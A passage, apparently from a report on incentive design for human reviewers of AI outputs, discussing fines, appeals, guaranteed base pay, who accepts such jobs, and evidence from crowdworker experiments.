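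Undeserved penalties can be common even when checks are fairly reliable. Suppose checks in the running example err 10% of the time. A careful reviewer then fails 18% of checks, and half of those failures are undeserved. If the fine is 30 and an undeserved fine feels twice as bad as its amount, the flat fee must rise by 0.27 per item to keep the careful reviewer in the job. Letting the reviewer appeal every failed check to a second expert would cost only 0.09 per item if each appeal costs 5. Appeals also reduce the checking errors that weaken the incentive to be careful.

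In the proofreading experiment, guaranteeing the base payment made no significant difference to the number of typos people found when a performance bonus was available. A principal who pays bonuses may therefore be able to take a simpler approach and promise the base payment for a minimal amount of work, so that nobody fears an unfair rejection.

### Who accepts the job

A payment scheme also affects who applies. Ho and colleagues deliberately prevented this in their picture experiment by recruiting people first and then showing each person only one version of the job. This design isolates the effect of pay on effort, but a principal who advertises a new scheme will get both effects. Holstein and colleagues cite a study of crowdsourcing contests by Patel and others in which the rewards changed who took part.

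Fines can drive away careful novices who might have improved with practice, while still attracting rubber-stampers who don't read the outputs. Suppose the bonus and fine are both 30, the principal checks one item in ten, and taking part costs 1.50 per item. Someone who works carefully but is right only 75% of the time would lose 0.50 per item after the cost of effort, while a rubber-stamper would make 0.30.

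Differences between people can matter more than the bonus. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. Sceptical participants accepted fewer wrong answers and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct ones. A principal could try to recruit sceptics, but applicants can easily claim to be sceptical if they know it will get them the job.

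Past performance is harder to fake. Kosinski, Bachrach and colleagues (2012) gave an IQ questionnaire to groups of workers on Mechanical Turk and found that groups with better reputations scored higher, but their scores didn't rise steadily with pay. If requesters seldom reject bad work, though, many of the workers who do it will have good ratings too. A short paid trial with gold questions gives the principal more direct evidence.

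These results may not carry over to employees. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026) reviews how studies of human–AI decision-making pay their participants. It covers only crowdworkers and excludes studies that rely solely on employees or students. A salaried reviewer may care more about keeping the job than about a small bonus, and can ask a manager to explain a rule or reconsider a penalty.
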